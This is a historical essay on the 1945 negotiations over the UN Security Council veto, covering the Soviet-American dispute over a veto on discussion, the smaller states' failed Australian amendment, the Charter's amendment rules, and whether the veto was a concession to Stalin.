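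Vandenberg also asked why a veto should apply to investigations. Pasvolsky replied that the other three sponsoring governments and France had already answered that question, so Britain had evidently dropped Cadogan's reading within nine days. The draft favored the smaller states on discussion, however, since no veto could prevent the parties to a dispute "from being heard by the Council".

At the same meeting Stettinius asked whether to make one last appeal to Stalin or Molotov over the formula. His colleagues mostly advised against it. The Soviets regarded the formula as Roosevelt's own commitment, and Stettinius expected them to treat any attempt to alter it as a breach of faith.

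### Moscow's reading

On the evening of 1 June, Gromyko told the other four powers that his government interpreted the voting formula as allowing a veto over the Council's discussion and consideration of a dispute, except that a party to the dispute could not vote. Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, informed the Commonwealth delegations two days later. In a second cable, Forde and Evatt observed that the Soviet reading "coincided exactly" with what Evatt had already called the strict meaning of the formula. Evatt had a motive for reading it harshly, because he wanted to remove the veto from peaceful settlement altogether, but he was also a former High Court judge with experience in interpreting legal texts.

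Because of the exception for parties, the Soviet Union could not have stopped the Council from discussing its own disputes. The Soviet reading would mainly have protected a permanent member's friends. For instance, Moscow could have blocked discussion of a quarrel between Yugoslavia and Italy.

The others replied on 2 June. Stettinius said the United States could not sign a Charter based on this interpretation. Senator Tom Connally, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, thought the Senate was unlikely to approve such a Charter, and Vandenberg said it definitely would not. Halifax called the proposal entirely unacceptable. Wellington Koo said that China on the whole preferred the Anglo-American view. Joseph Paul-Boncour of France also leaned toward it, though he had not yet been able to study a French translation.

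Halifax reported a head-on clash to London and described three possible courses. The powers could tell the conference that there was no point in continuing unless they overcame the disagreement. They could amend the draft Charter to exempt discussion from the veto. The conference would approve this, but the Soviet Union might then refuse to sign. Or they could finish the Charter, and perhaps sign it, on condition that it would not take effect until they had agreed on what the formula meant. Halifax recommended the third course but warned that the others might not accept it.

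The Commonwealth delegates wanted the public worldwide to know which government stood alone, but also to avoid any vote that might drive the Soviet Union out. In their account, only the Americans explicitly threatened to stay out. The others inferred the danger that the Soviet Union would leave.

### The meeting of 4 June

Stettinius, Pasvolsky and their colleague James Dunn met Gromyko and two of his advisers on the afternoon of 4 June. *Memorandum by Mr. Robert W. Hartley of the United States Delegation* (Hartley, 1945) records an hour of argument.

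Gromyko said that the Council's first step in a dispute could start a chain of events that led to enforcement and ultimately to war. He argued that the present war had shown that the great powers needed to be unanimous from that first step onward, and that discussion was sometimes the most important link in the chain. He promised that a permanent member would veto discussion only in rare cases, when it would damage the organization.

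Pasvolsky admitted that discussion might occasionally have serious consequences. He thought the veto should begin to apply when the Council decided to do something, such as investigate. Before then the Council had to hold a hearing, because no permanent member could sensibly refuse to discuss a situation before knowing what it was. If the five permanent members later agreed that more discussion would make things worse, they could end it.

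Stettinius returned from a telephone call and read aloud from the Yalta minutes. He said Roosevelt had always been clear that any nation could bring its problem to the Council for discussion without a vote. Gromyko replied that the passage was an interpretation of the Yalta decision, not the decision itself. He was right about the text, but Molotov had accepted the formula at Yalta after saying that Stettinius's explanation had clarified it. When Stettinius remarked that the two sides were divided over "such a little thing", Gromyko asked why the Americans did not then agree with the Soviet reading.

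Stettinius then gave the example of an imagined dispute between Mexico and Honduras over fishing rights. One of Gromyko's advisers, Novikov, said that the Council would obviously have to vote before discussing it. The other, Golunsky, said that the Council would need a vote to put the dispute on its agenda, so the only question was whether that vote was procedural. Pasvolsky insisted that no vote was necessary. Golunsky asked how the Council would choose between several items. Pasvolsky replied that it would then be voting on their order, not on whether to discuss them.

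Pasvolsky next said that the Council might vote to stop a discussion that was aggravating a dispute, and that the veto would apply to that vote. Stettinius agreed. Golunsky at once saw a difficulty in the American position, which let a permanent member veto a motion to stop a discussion but not a motion to start one.

### Where the chain begins

Gromyko's argument left out the vetoes at later stages. A permanent member that allowed a discussion could still block an investigation, a finding that the peace was threatened, and any sanctions or use of force. His argument therefore holds only if discussion does harm by itself, perhaps by turning opinion against a government or by leading members to commit publicly to positions they cannot easily abandon. Stalin's complaint at Yalta about hostile opinion in 1939 shows that the worry was real, but as Roosevelt had told him, nobody could prevent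 debate in the Assembly.

Pasvolsky's argument also had weaknesses. Great powers have embassies and intelligence services, so they seldom need a Council hearing to learn what a dispute is about. And if the Council needs the facts before it judges a dispute, it should be free to investigate, but the Americans had agreed that any permanent member not party to the dispute could veto an investigation. In effect, Pasvolsky accepted Gromyko's chain of events and disagreed only about where it began.

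Golunsky's objection was also good. The rules can reasonably make discussion easy to start and hard to stop, but it is then difficult to maintain that starting a discussion is procedural while stopping one is substantive. The Council later voted on its agenda, as Golunsky had said it must, but treated the vote as procedural, which gave the Americans the result they wanted.

The stronger argument for free discussion was political. Forde and Evatt noted that no country had been able to stop the League Council from hearing a case. The Soviet reading would have made the new organization weaker than the League in this respect, and the two men doubted that enough governments would ratify such a Charter.

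### Hopkins and Stalin

Truman had sent Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, to Moscow in late May to repair relations with Stalin, which had deteriorated badly, mainly over Poland. Stettinius now used the visit to bypass Gromyko. He cabled the American position to Ambassador Averell Harriman on 2 June and soon sent a supplement. In the supplement, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union*, Stettinius (1945) recommended that Harriman and Hopkins cite two paragraphs of his Yalta statement on the importance of full discussion. A week earlier the delegation had rejected an appeal to Moscow that would have requested a change to the Yalta formula, but now the Americans could present themselves as defending the formula.

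Hopkins raised the matter at his last meeting with Stalin, on 6 June. Harriman (1945), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the President*, told Truman it was clear that Stalin "had not understood at all the issues between us". Molotov defended the Soviet position, but Stalin overruled him and accepted the American one. Stalin added that he did not think "a country is virtuous because it is small" and talked at some length about the trouble small nations had caused. He was quite ready to say this in public, and he would not let such countries affect Soviet interests.

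Harriman believed that Molotov did not always report to Stalin truthfully, and he took this conversation as further proof. His account is plausible. At Yalta Stalin had correctly summarized when a party to a dispute could vote, but in Bohlen's minutes nobody asks him whether a permanent member outside a dispute could stop the Council from discussing it. Roberts mentions the view that Stalin may have thought the Soviet Union kept that power. But Harriman was reporting on a mission he wanted Truman to consider a success, and a show of ignorance let Stalin give way without admitting his government had been wrong. Roberts dates Stalin's intervention to the end of May, but this is too early, because Gromyko was still defending the Soviet reading on 4 June.

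Whatever Stalin had understood before, the concession cost him little. It gave small states a hearing and no power over the Soviet Union.

Gromyko told the other four powers of the decision on 7 June. Their meeting ended at 4:15 p.m., and by 5:00 Stettinius had informed the conference's steering committee and the press. The next morning, according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945), he urged his colleagues to play down the Soviet "diplomatic defeat". Connally agreed that neither side had won a decisive victory, but later in the meeting he suggested that the United States could be generous to Gromyko after its victory. *Time* called the agreement the most conspicuous of Stalin's concessions that month, though perhaps not the biggest.

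### The statement of 7 June

The four sponsoring governments now issued their statement on voting, and France associated itself with it. The United Nations survey of Council practice includes the text as an annex. The statement classed the following matters as procedural:

- the Council's rules of procedure, how it chose its president, and when and where it met
- setting up bodies to help the Council do its work
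- inviting states outside the Council to join a discussion that concerned them

In addition, no member could "alone" prevent the Council from considering and discussing a dispute that a state had brought to it, or prevent the parties from being heard. But any five members together could still keep a complaint off the agenda by withholding their votes. The smaller states did not get the hearing without any vote that Pasvolsky had argued for on 4 June.

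A permanent member could veto almost everything after discussion. The governments justified this by applying Gromyko's argument to the steps that followed discussion. They wrote that a decision beyond discussion might "initiate a chain of events which might, in the end, require the Council" to use enforcement. A UN working group quoted this passage again in 1998 in a paper republished by Global Policy Forum. In the governments' account, the chain began when the Council ordered an investigation, called on states to settle their differences, or made recommendations to them. An investigation might aggravate a dispute. If it showed that the dispute endangered peace, the Council would have to take further steps or fail in its duty.

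The own-dispute abstention still applied to these early steps.

The governments answered only one of the smaller states' questions individually, question 19, and said that their statement made the other answers clear. They thought that the Charter indicated which voting rule applied to each of the Council's functions, and that important doubtful cases were unlikely. If one did arise, the Council would need seven votes, including those of all the permanent members, to decide whether the matter was procedural. Any permanent member could therefore veto a decision to treat a matter as procedural.

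The legal force of the statement was uncertain. During the drafting in May, Congressman Sol Bloom asked whether such a statement would bind the United States permanently, and Stettinius said yes. Bloom pointed out that it would bind only the four governments that made it, and that a majority might override them. Pasvolsky thought its content might go into the Charter as a definition of procedural matters, but the Charter contains no such definition.

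### The double veto

The answer to question 19 let a permanent member extend its own veto by using a "double veto". It could first vote against treating a proposal as procedural and then, once the proposal counted as substantive, vote against the proposal itself.

The Soviet Union used the 1945 statement in 1948. The Communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia that February, and Chile complained to the Council that the Soviet Union was behind the coup. In May the Council considered a proposal for a subcommittee of three members to hear evidence and testimony. The statement supported both sides, because it treated setting up a subsidiary body as procedural but let a permanent member veto an investigation.

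On 24 May the Council voted first on whether the proposal was procedural. Eight members voted that it was, the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted that it was not, and one member abstained. The president of the Council, a Frenchman, ruled that the proposal was substantive because a permanent member had voted no. Six members voted to overturn his ruling, one short of the seven they needed. The Council then voted nine to two for the subcommittee, but the Soviet veto defeated the proposal.

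Later presidents were less accommodating of the double veto. In September 1950 a majority of the Council wanted to invite a representative of Communist China to a discussion of Taiwan. The Nationalist government still held China's seat, and its delegate tried to block the invitation with a double veto. The 1945 statement had classed such invitations as procedural, and the Council's British president, Gladwyn Jebb, ruled that the Chinese vote did not amount to a veto. The members did not overturn his ruling, so it stood under the Council's rules.

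The last attempt came in September 1959, after Laos had accused North Vietnam of supporting attacks on its territory. The United States, Britain and France proposed a subcommittee to examine statements about Laos and make inquiries. The Soviet Union objected, much as it had in 1948, that this was an investigation and so subject to veto. This time the Council's Italian president ruled that the Council was only setting up a subsidiary body. The proposal passed ten to one. The Soviet Union called the resolution void, but the subcommittee arrived in Laos about a week later.

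## The smaller states' case against the veto at San Francisco

Stalin's concession protected discussion, but many other governments at San Francisco objected to the vetoes that remained. The official index to the conference records (United Nations, 1955) lists 23 governments, besides the four sponsors, that submitted amendments or comments on the voting rule. Evatt and Peter Fraser, the prime minister of New Zealand, led the opposition in the committee on the Security Council. In *The Yalta Voting Formula*, Francis Wilcox (1945) recalls debates so heated that people called the committee's room the "Madison Square Garden" of San Francisco.

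The critics made five main claims:

- All states are equal in law.
- No one should judge their own case.
- The League had shown what vetoes do.
- Conciliation carries no risk of war, so the great powers do not need a veto over it.
- Governments should not adopt an untested rule that they cannot later change.

Evatt relied mainly on the last two.

### Equality and judging one's own case

In the Moscow declaration of 1943, the great powers had promised an organization based on the sovereign equality of states. Smaller states argued that a veto for five members broke this promise. The great powers answered that they would carry most of the burden of keeping the peace. James quotes Connally as saying that because the United States would supply most of the resources and manpower, it should keep "the right to say 'no.'"

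The principle of equality does not settle which voting rule to adopt. The League had treated its Council members equally by giving each a veto. Equality is also as much an argument against permanent seats as against vetoes, and the leading critics did not expect to abolish permanent seats. Fraser accepted that only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could keep the peace. According to the Evening Post's *Veto on Discussion* (1945), he thought it would be ridiculous to let the small powers decide questions of aggression by vote.

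The principle that no one should judge their own case was a stronger argument against the veto on enforcement, and the Americans and British had defended that principle at Dumbarton Oaks. The great powers now answered on practical grounds. Connally argued in a later UN debate that a Council decision against the determined opposition of a permanent member would mean war. James adds that the Council is not a court, so a rule for judges does not automatically apply to it.

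By the middle of May, the smaller states saw no hope of removing the veto on the use of force and were concentrating on peaceful settlement, according to an Associated Press report in the Auckland Star's *Veto Powers* (1945). Evatt told reporters that he did not mind a veto on a "shooting-match", because the big powers would have to do the shooting, but he objected to one on a "talking match".

After this retreat, the principle had little bearing on the critics' remaining objections. They had stopped contesting the only kind of decision in which a great power could judge its own case, and the vetoes they still opposed belonged to permanent members that were not parties to the dispute.

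### The lesson of the League

With the League in mind, New Zealand and several other small states feared that the unanimity rule would paralyse the new organization and eventually destroy it. The great powers replied that their plan had fewer vetoes than the League. According to U.S. State Department minutes, the Chinese asked in late May to add two points to the sponsors' draft statement: elected members would no longer have individual vetoes, and the permanent members were not gaining a new right, because the League's permanent members had always had a veto. Wilcox also counts the Charter's voting rules as real progress because the General Assembly would decide most questions by simple majority, whereas the League's Assembly had generally needed unanimity.

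Reducing the number of vetoes from as many as fifteen to five should make it easier for the Council to act. But elected members of the Security Council did not have the veto that elected members of the League Council could use to protect themselves. They might have to carry out sanctions they had voted against, while a permanent member never would.

The League's history supports the veto's critics only in part. In October 1931 Japan cast the only vote against a Council resolution calling on it to withdraw its troops in Manchuria, and under the unanimity rule its vote was enough to defeat the resolution. But vetoes do not explain the League's later failures over Manchuria and Ethiopia, and its members' unwillingness to act was at least as serious a problem as its voting rule.

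### Conciliation without a veto

On 17 May Evatt told the committee that he could find no satisfactory argument for a veto over peaceful settlement. As Forde and Evatt reported to Canberra, he pointed out that one great power with no part in a dispute could block a peaceful settlement procedure even if the other ten Council members and all the parties wanted it.

Suppose two South American states quarrel over a border and both want the Council to recommend arbitration. If ten members vote in favor and the Soviet Union votes against, the recommendation fails, even though the Soviet Union has no stake in the border and the recommendation would not be binding.

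The veto would do little harm in this example, because two governments that both want arbitration can arrange it themselves. It matters more when one of them is reluctant, because a permanent member that wanted to protect that government could block a Council recommendation that might put pressure on it.

The great powers replied in their statement of 7 June that an investigation or a recommendation could begin a "chain of events" that might eventually oblige the Council to use force. But Evatt was willing to keep the veto on enforcement. A permanent member that had lost a vote on mediation could still block sanctions and military action, so it could not be forced into a war against its will.

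The great powers had a better argument about the Council's authority. If seven members recommended a settlement over a great power's objection, and the party that power supported ignored the recommendation, the same power could veto enforcement and the Council would look weak. Evatt thought inaction was the greater danger. In *Evatt to Chifley* (Evatt, 1945), a cable of 11 June to Ben Chifley, Australia's acting prime minister, he called conciliation the Council's most important function and wanted it to begin early enough to avoid "all reasonable chance of force being used".

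### The Australian amendment

Evatt had considered several ways of weakening the veto. James mentions one proposal to require no votes from three permanent members to defeat a motion, and another to pass vetoed matters to a regional organization. Australia finally put a narrower amendment to a vote, which would have removed the veto only from peaceful settlement. Any seven members could then have ordered an investigation or recommended a way to settle a dispute. Parties to the dispute would still have had to abstain, and each permanent member would have kept its veto over enforcement.

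In Churchill's example of a Chinese claim to Hong Kong, the Australian amendment would have allowed any seven of the nine members outside the dispute to pass a recommendation. The United States, the Soviet Union and France would have had no veto over it.

Fourteen delegations strongly supported the Australian position in the debate that began on 17 May. They were Canada, New Zealand, Belgium, Greece, Egypt, the Philippines and eight Latin American countries, including Brazil and Mexico. Only nine opposed it: the four sponsors, Ukraine, White Russia, Czechoslovakia, Norway and Yugoslavia. The two Soviet republics that had gained seats through the Yalta bargain were already helping to defend the Yalta formula. South Africa said it would vote for the formula, whatever its merits, to keep the great powers united.

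### France changes sides

France took the same position as South Africa, although it had submitted amendments that would have applied the veto to the Council's "decisions" but not to its "recommendations". Since the Council can only make recommendations about how to settle a dispute, the French proposal would have had much the same effect on dispute settlement as the Australian one.

France had arrived at San Francisco as a possible leader of the smaller states. According to James, France had signalled beforehand that it would not take a permanent seat. The summaries in the U.S. State Department's *List of papers* describe a more limited disagreement over whether France would join the sponsors in calling the conference. In February 1945 the French were willing to join if they could still propose amendments to the Dumbarton Oaks plan. The British looked for wording that would allow this, but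 on 2 March the Soviet government refused to change the invitation. The invitations went out three days later without France as a sponsor.

Once it was clear the other great powers would have a veto, the French wanted one too. James quotes a French diplomat who admitted in a cable to Paris that the veto might sometimes be a grave annoyance, but said it could also stop the Council from "meddling unduly in affairs which are our own". France had an empire to protect, and during the conference it sent troops into Syria and Lebanon without the consent of either government. In a dispute with Syria, a veto would have protected France from sanctions, though not from recommendations.

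The historian Stephen Schlesinger, whom James quotes, thinks France's decision to take its seat caused the campaign against the veto to collapse gradually. But Evatt and Fraser fought on for almost four weeks after France accepted the formula on 17 May. The smaller states had lost the one great power that might have argued for them in the private meetings of the five.

### Connally tears up the Charter

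On 8 June, the morning after the sponsors issued their statement, Connally told the American delegation that he planned to deal with the remaining opposition by telling the small powers that the United States considered the wording essential if it was to join, according to U.S. State Department minutes. Stettinius said that it was now up to the United States to lead and "to throw its weight around".

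Connally carried out the plan theatrically. By his own account, which James reproduces, he stood before the delegates with a draft of the Charter in his hands and told them that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they could also say, "We tore up the charter!" He then tore up the draft, flung the pieces on the table and stared at one delegate after another.

By 11 June Evatt expected to lose. He cabled Chifley that an amendment needed a two-thirds majority and that many governments would probably abstain. He believed that most of them agreed with him but would yield under great pressure and hope to improve the Charter later. He still planned to force a vote, to carry the protest "to the last logical point". Chifley was anxious to avoid a deadlock, and Evatt assured him that the Charter would not be in danger.

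He also had a tactical reason to persist, since he wrote that giving in on 7 June would have left Australia in great difficulty on other outstanding matters.

### The two votes

The committee rejected the Australian amendment shortly before 1:15 a.m. on 13 June, when Evatt cabled the result home (*Evatt to Chifley*, Evatt, 1945). Ten delegations voted for it, twenty voted against, fifteen abstained and five were absent. Those that voted with Australia included New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba. India abstained, as did Belgium and Canada, which had spoken in favor in May. Evatt called the vote "remarkable evidence of general approval" for his view.

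He was right that support for the idea was wider than ten votes, but the amendment failed because of the twenty votes against it, not the abstentions. If all fifteen abstainers had voted for it, the result would have been 25 to 20, well short of two-thirds. If the five absent delegations had also voted for it, it would still have fallen short, with 30 votes out of 50.

The committee then approved the Yalta formula itself by 30 votes to 2, with Colombia and Cuba against and 15 abstentions. James dates this vote to 20 June, a week too late. According to the United Nations index, the committee took up the voting article on 13 June and was drafting its report by 16 June. James probably confused the committee's meeting with that of the commission it reported to, which met on 20 June to adopt the text.

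Abstentions mattered much more in this vote. The conference required a two-thirds majority for the text of the Charter as well as for amendments. If the fifteen abstainers had voted no, the result would have been 30 to 17, and the formula would have failed because it needed 32 votes. The smaller states never had the votes to rewrite the formula, but together they could have blocked it. Connally's threat was therefore more relevant to this vote than to the one on the Australian amendment.

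Several Spanish-speaking countries in the Americas later resented the suggestion that they had abstained under pressure. There certainly was pressure, but some governments may have judged that a Charter with the veto was better than no Charter.

### Who might have refused to join

The Charter could take effect only after all five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it, so any of the five could legally have stopped it. James argues that the organization could in practice have done without France or China, but not without the United States, the Soviet Union or Britain.

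The American threat was credible if the smaller states meant to abolish the veto altogether. Ratification needed two-thirds of the Senate, and Truman wrote in his memoirs that the Senate would not have passed any arrangement that lacked a veto. The United States also had an alternative. James reports that Connally, answering another proposal, blurted out that it could make an alliance with Britain and Russia "and be done with it".

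The Australian amendment would have kept the veto over the use of force, which senators cared about most. Vandenberg disliked the Yalta formula, and he and Connally had just invoked the Senate in arguing against a veto over discussion. The Senate is unlikely to have rejected the Charter because a great power could not veto mediation between two other states.

A Soviet refusal was harder to rule out. The Otago Daily Times' *San Francisco Talks* (1945) reported on 23 May that at least two of the great-power delegations were spreading word that Russia would not ratify the Charter if the small nations amended the veto. This was a rumor, and some of those spreading it may have wanted to blame Moscow for a rule they also liked. But Stalin had twice rejected limits on the veto in 1944, and the Australian amendment would have taken away his power to shield a friendly government from an unwelcome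 investigation or recommendation. He might have accepted this, as he had accepted free discussion, but nobody could be sure, and the Americans did not want to take the risk.

So the American threat depended partly on the Soviet one. James quotes the journalist James Reston, who wrote that the Soviet government and the American Senate both opposed weakening the veto, and that "no group of nations can withstand such a coalition".

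The smaller states could make no comparable threat. They could have voted the formula down, but most of them needed the organization more than the great powers did. Australia intended from the start to support the final Charter even if its amendments failed.

### The veto over amendments

The smaller states hoped to change the formula later if they could not change it in 1945. Fraser said that nations should build sluice-gates to let "the waters of progress" through, rather than dams to hold them back. But the great powers also wanted a veto over amendments to the Charter. Evatt objected that this would give them a "veto in perpetuity".

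Evatt's alternative, as Dee describes it in *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter*, required two successive sessions of the Assembly to approve an amendment by two-thirds, with three of the five permanent members concurring. One or two permanent members could not then have blocked a change. Evatt saw the Charter as a temporary document for the transition from war to peace, and seven other countries supported his plan. The Soviet Union wanted a permanent Charter. The Americans had some sympathy with Evatt but would not let other countries amend a treaty that the Senate had approved.

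The objection was serious, because under Evatt's rule other states could have changed the obligations of the United States without its consent. But the final rule exposed every smaller state to the same risk. Under Article 108 of the Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all the permanent members. It then binds every member, including those that voted against it. Only a permanent member can block an amendment alone, by withholding ratification.

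On 8 June the American delegation discussed a clause that would let a state leave the organization if it could not accept an amendment. Vandenberg pointed out that the clause would be useless to the United States, which could veto any amendment it could not accept.

The conference left withdrawal out of the Charter, but a committee report recorded the understanding that a member could leave if it could not accept an amendment, or if an amendment won the necessary majority but was not ratified. Smaller states could therefore leave in protest if a great power blocked a reform. On 25 June Gromyko told the Americans that his government disapproved of the statement on withdrawal.

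The smaller states also asked for a conference to review the Charter after some years. The great powers at first wanted to require a three-fourths vote of the Assembly to call one. By 8 June the Americans were willing to accept two-thirds and did not feel strongly about setting a date. News of this had leaked, and Hamilton Fish Armstrong, an adviser to the American delegation, complained that the leak had weakened its bargaining position.

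The result was Article 109, which allowed two-thirds of the Assembly and any seven members of the Council to call a review conference, with no veto. If no conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, the proposal to call one would go on that session's agenda, and a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members could then approve it.

But the conference can only recommend changes. If it had met in 1956 and two-thirds of the delegates had voted to remove the veto from peaceful settlement, two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members, would still have had to ratify the change. The Soviet Union or any other permanent member could have stopped it by not ratifying it. Time's *International This Is It* noted that the smaller nations had placed great hopes in later amendments and that a future convention was the best they could get. The Assembly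 took up the question in 1955, but no review conference followed.

Truman told the closing session that the Charter would be "expanded and improved as time goes on". He compared it with the American Constitution, which is also hard to amend, though no single American state can veto an amendment.

### What the smaller states won

Dee finds that Evatt got none of the amendments to the veto that he sought. But she counts 26 of Australia's 38 formal amendments to the Dumbarton Oaks plan as adopted by the conference, in full or in principle, or made unnecessary by other changes. These included protection for the territorial integrity and political independence of states, a cause Fraser had also taken up.

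The smaller states' most important gain was a stronger General Assembly. The great powers had wanted to limit it to general principles and broad recommendations. Evatt first proposed letting it discuss anything affecting international relations. The great powers feared that majorities would interfere in their domestic affairs, so he changed this to anything within the scope of the Charter, which bars intervention in domestic matters. The Soviets still resisted, so he offered three versions and demanded that they accept one, and with American support he succeeded.

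The Assembly can debate a dispute and recommend a solution even when a veto has stopped the Council. But Article 12 forbids the Assembly to make recommendations on a dispute that the Council is dealing with, unless the Council asks. Evatt had wanted the Assembly to be able to take over a dispute once three-quarters of its members judged that the Council had stopped doing its job, but the great powers refused.

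Latin American governments won another limit on the Council's control. They already had plans for a regional defence system and did not want a permanent member to be able to veto its use. Australia had similar worries after Japan's wartime attacks. The solution was Article 51, based on a British formula. It lets states defend themselves, alone or together, against an armed attack until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. They do not need the Council's permission to start, so a veto cannot prevent them from doing so.

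## Whether the veto was a concession to the Soviet Union

By June 1945 all five permanent members were defending the veto against the smaller states, the United States most loudly. This does not fit the popular story that Stalin forced the veto on reluctant partners. CNN repeated that story in 2022, after Russia vetoed Council action on its invasion of Ukraine. In a passage that James quotes, CNN said that Roosevelt could get Russia and others to accept his plan only by letting them block action against themselves, and that Stalin had insisted on that power.

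People who call the veto the price of Soviet membership are making three claims at once:

- The Soviet Union would have stayed out of an organization that had no veto.
- The Western powers did not want a veto for themselves.
- They granted one in order to bring the Soviet Union in.

The veto was a concession only if all three claims are true. If Stalin would have joined anyway, the Western powers didn't need to grant him a veto to secure Soviet membership. They also gave up little by letting him have one if they wanted the veto themselves.

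### Whether Moscow would have joined without a veto

Nobody asked Stalin to join a security organization without a veto, so any conclusion about whether the veto was a concession has to be inferred from what his government planned, what it gave up and what else it could have done.

Great-power unanimity is a recurring theme in the Soviet papers from Shtein's draft of December 1943 onward. According to *A League of Their Own*, Roberts's study of the Russian archives, the memorandum that Moscow sent its allies in August 1944 required the consent of all permanent members for enforcement. The confidential instructions to Gromyko's delegation ranked unanimity and the Council's role and composition as the most important issues at Dumbarton Oaks. That November, Stalin publicly called unanimity among the great powers an "essential condition" of the organization's success.

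The Soviets were flexible on other matters, accepting a permanent seat for France, an international court, a larger role for the Assembly and the admission of states that had not fought in the war. Since they gave way on so much but held out for months on the veto, they probably meant what they said about it.

Historians disagree about how much Stalin wanted the organization. In *The Soviet View of the United Nations*, Dallin (1959) thought Moscow remained a member out of a "practical calculus" that belonging was better than staying away, though he admitted he had no direct knowledge of how the Kremlin reasoned. In *The Creation of the United Nations Organization as a Factor in Soviet Foreign Policy*, Dolff (2010) used Molotov's files to argue that Stalin attached great importance to the project. The war had killed some 25 million Soviet citizens, so a body that could stop a revived Germany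 was worth having, and a leading place in it would also bring prestige. In Dolff's account, the veto was an "ultimate fail-safe" in case the organization turned against the Soviet Union.

Both views imply that Stalin would have refused to join without a veto. If he cared little about the organization, he had no reason to let a capitalist majority order sanctions against him. If he cared a great deal, he wanted a group of great powers acting together, not a council that could outvote one of them.

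Stalin also had a fairly good alternative to joining. The Red Army held eastern Europe, and Dolff finds that Stalin never meant to entrust Soviet security to an untested body and went on building a belt of buffer states. If he had stayed out, he would have lost prestige and left his rivals in control of the new organization, but he would not have been defenceless.

The Soviets did not always insist on a veto, however. In 1943 they helped found the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA), which supplied food and other aid to countries freed from occupation. Dolff recounts that they proposed unanimous voting in its four-power Central Committee, mostly failed to get it, and joined anyway. In practice the committee nearly always decided by consensus, and the Soviet Union badly needed the supplies UNRRA distributed. In 1957 the Soviet Union also became a founding member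 of the International Atomic Energy Agency, where it had no veto.

The Security Council's distinctive power was to order sanctions and use force. Stalin would very probably have refused to join without a veto over those decisions. It is much less certain that he also needed one over investigations and mediation, since he gave up parts of his original demand at Yalta and again in June 1945. Roberts thinks Stalin most likely retreated at Yalta because he wanted an organization that would keep the great powers united for 50 years, and judged that satisfying his partners was more important than avoiding the risk of hostile debate.

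### What Washington and London wanted for themselves

The Western powers wanted a veto themselves. In December 1943, according to James, American planners were still weighing whether decisions on disputes and the use of force should require a three-fourths vote or the agreement of all four powers. By July 1944 they had settled on requiring all four to agree. Roberts notes that the proposals Washington circulated before Dumbarton Oaks contained the principle of great-power unanimity, and they went out more than three weeks before Moscow's.

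The planners had the Senate in mind. That autumn Connally (1943), in *Declaratory of War and Peace Aims of the United States*, presented a resolution in favor of an international authority with power to prevent aggression. The resolution, which the Senate passed in November, included the condition that the United States would join "acting through its constitutional processes". The American Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and senators did not intend to hand that power to a foreign council.

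Under Article 43 of the Charter, states supply troops to the Council through special agreements, which each state ratifies by its own "constitutional processes", a phrase the Senate had also used. Even without a veto, then, the Council could not have sent American soldiers to fight unless the United States had first agreed to provide them. But the United States needed a veto to keep a majority from ordering it to stop trading with another country, or ordering other countries to stop trading with it.

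James collects evidence that American leaders were enthusiastic about the veto. Truman recalled that all his experts, "civil and military", favored it. Vandenberg was "thrilled" to find the veto power so conservative from a nationalist point of view. Henry Cabot Lodge Jr. said his grandfather, who had led the Senate's fight against the League, would have approved of the Charter. James contrasts these statements with the legal scholar Jennifer Trahan's account that the Americans and British had qualms about Stalin's approach and eventually acquiesced.

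Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Truman published his memoirs in 1955, after years of conflict with Moscow. The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2, but that vote doesn't show whether it would have approved a Charter without a veto. A veto alone was also not enough to win the Senate over, because the United States would have had one in the League of Nations, and the Senate still rejected membership. Vandenberg told his colleagues in May 1945 that he accepted the Yalta formula only because he had to. He probably liked a veto over enforcement but disliked one over investigations.

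James and Trahan are also partly discussing different things. The qualms she describes were mainly about letting a state vote in its own dispute, while Truman was defending the veto as a whole. Those qualms were real. Sumner Welles, the senior State Department official who oversaw the early planning, said in 1943 that no power could have the right "to veto action against itself" if it turned to aggression. According to *Revisionism and the Security Council Veto* (Nelson, 1974), British officials wanted a party to a dispute to abstain even when the Council voted on using force.

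Their political chiefs were less attached to the principle. On 4 February 1945, the first evening at Yalta, Churchill said he was inclined to accept the Soviet position, and Eden disagreed with him in front of the Americans. Two days later Churchill was going through the case of Hong Kong with evident satisfaction. Roosevelt had already begun to worry about a quarrel with Mexico. James concludes that several politicians lost their doubts once they imagined their own countries being accused, and the examples of Churchill and Roosevelt support his conclusion.

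### Why the veto was worth more to Moscow

All the great powers wanted a veto, but some needed it more than others. The original Council of eleven needed seven votes to act (James incorrectly says six), so any five members could block a decision without a veto.

If no member had held a veto, the United States would have needed four other Council members to withhold their votes to block a resolution it opposed. Britain, France and Nationalist China were likely candidates, as was any Latin American country with an elected seat. Twenty of the UN's 51 founding members were Latin American republics, so at least one would usually have held a seat. James cites the legal scholar David Caron, who also thought the United States could have protected itself without a veto by finding a few other votes.

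Without the veto, the Soviet Union would also have needed four other members on its side to block a decision, and it did not have them. Of the first six elected members, chosen in January 1946, only Poland had a Soviet-backed government. In the Czechoslovak case of 1948, only Ukraine voted with the Soviet Union, so without the veto the Soviets would have been three votes short of blocking the investigation.

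Roberts reports that Litvinov's commission worried about a pro-American bloc of Latin American states. Litvinov opposed a permanent seat for France because he expected it to strengthen Britain's position. His colleague Solomon Lozovsky warned of an Anglo-American bloc but thought France might be useful to Moscow. The Soviet government accepted the French seat in August 1944, it seems mainly to please the Americans.

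A state with few allies needs a veto much more often than a state with many. Suppose a state objects to a resolution and needs four allies to block it without a veto. If each of the other ten members independently has an even chance of sharing the objection, the state will find at least four allies 83 percent of the time, so it needs a veto in only about one case in six. If each member has a one in ten chance, the state finds enough allies about 1 percent of the time and almost always needs its veto. These odds are invented, and real governments do not vote independently, but the Soviet Union in 1945 was much closer to the second situation than the United States was.

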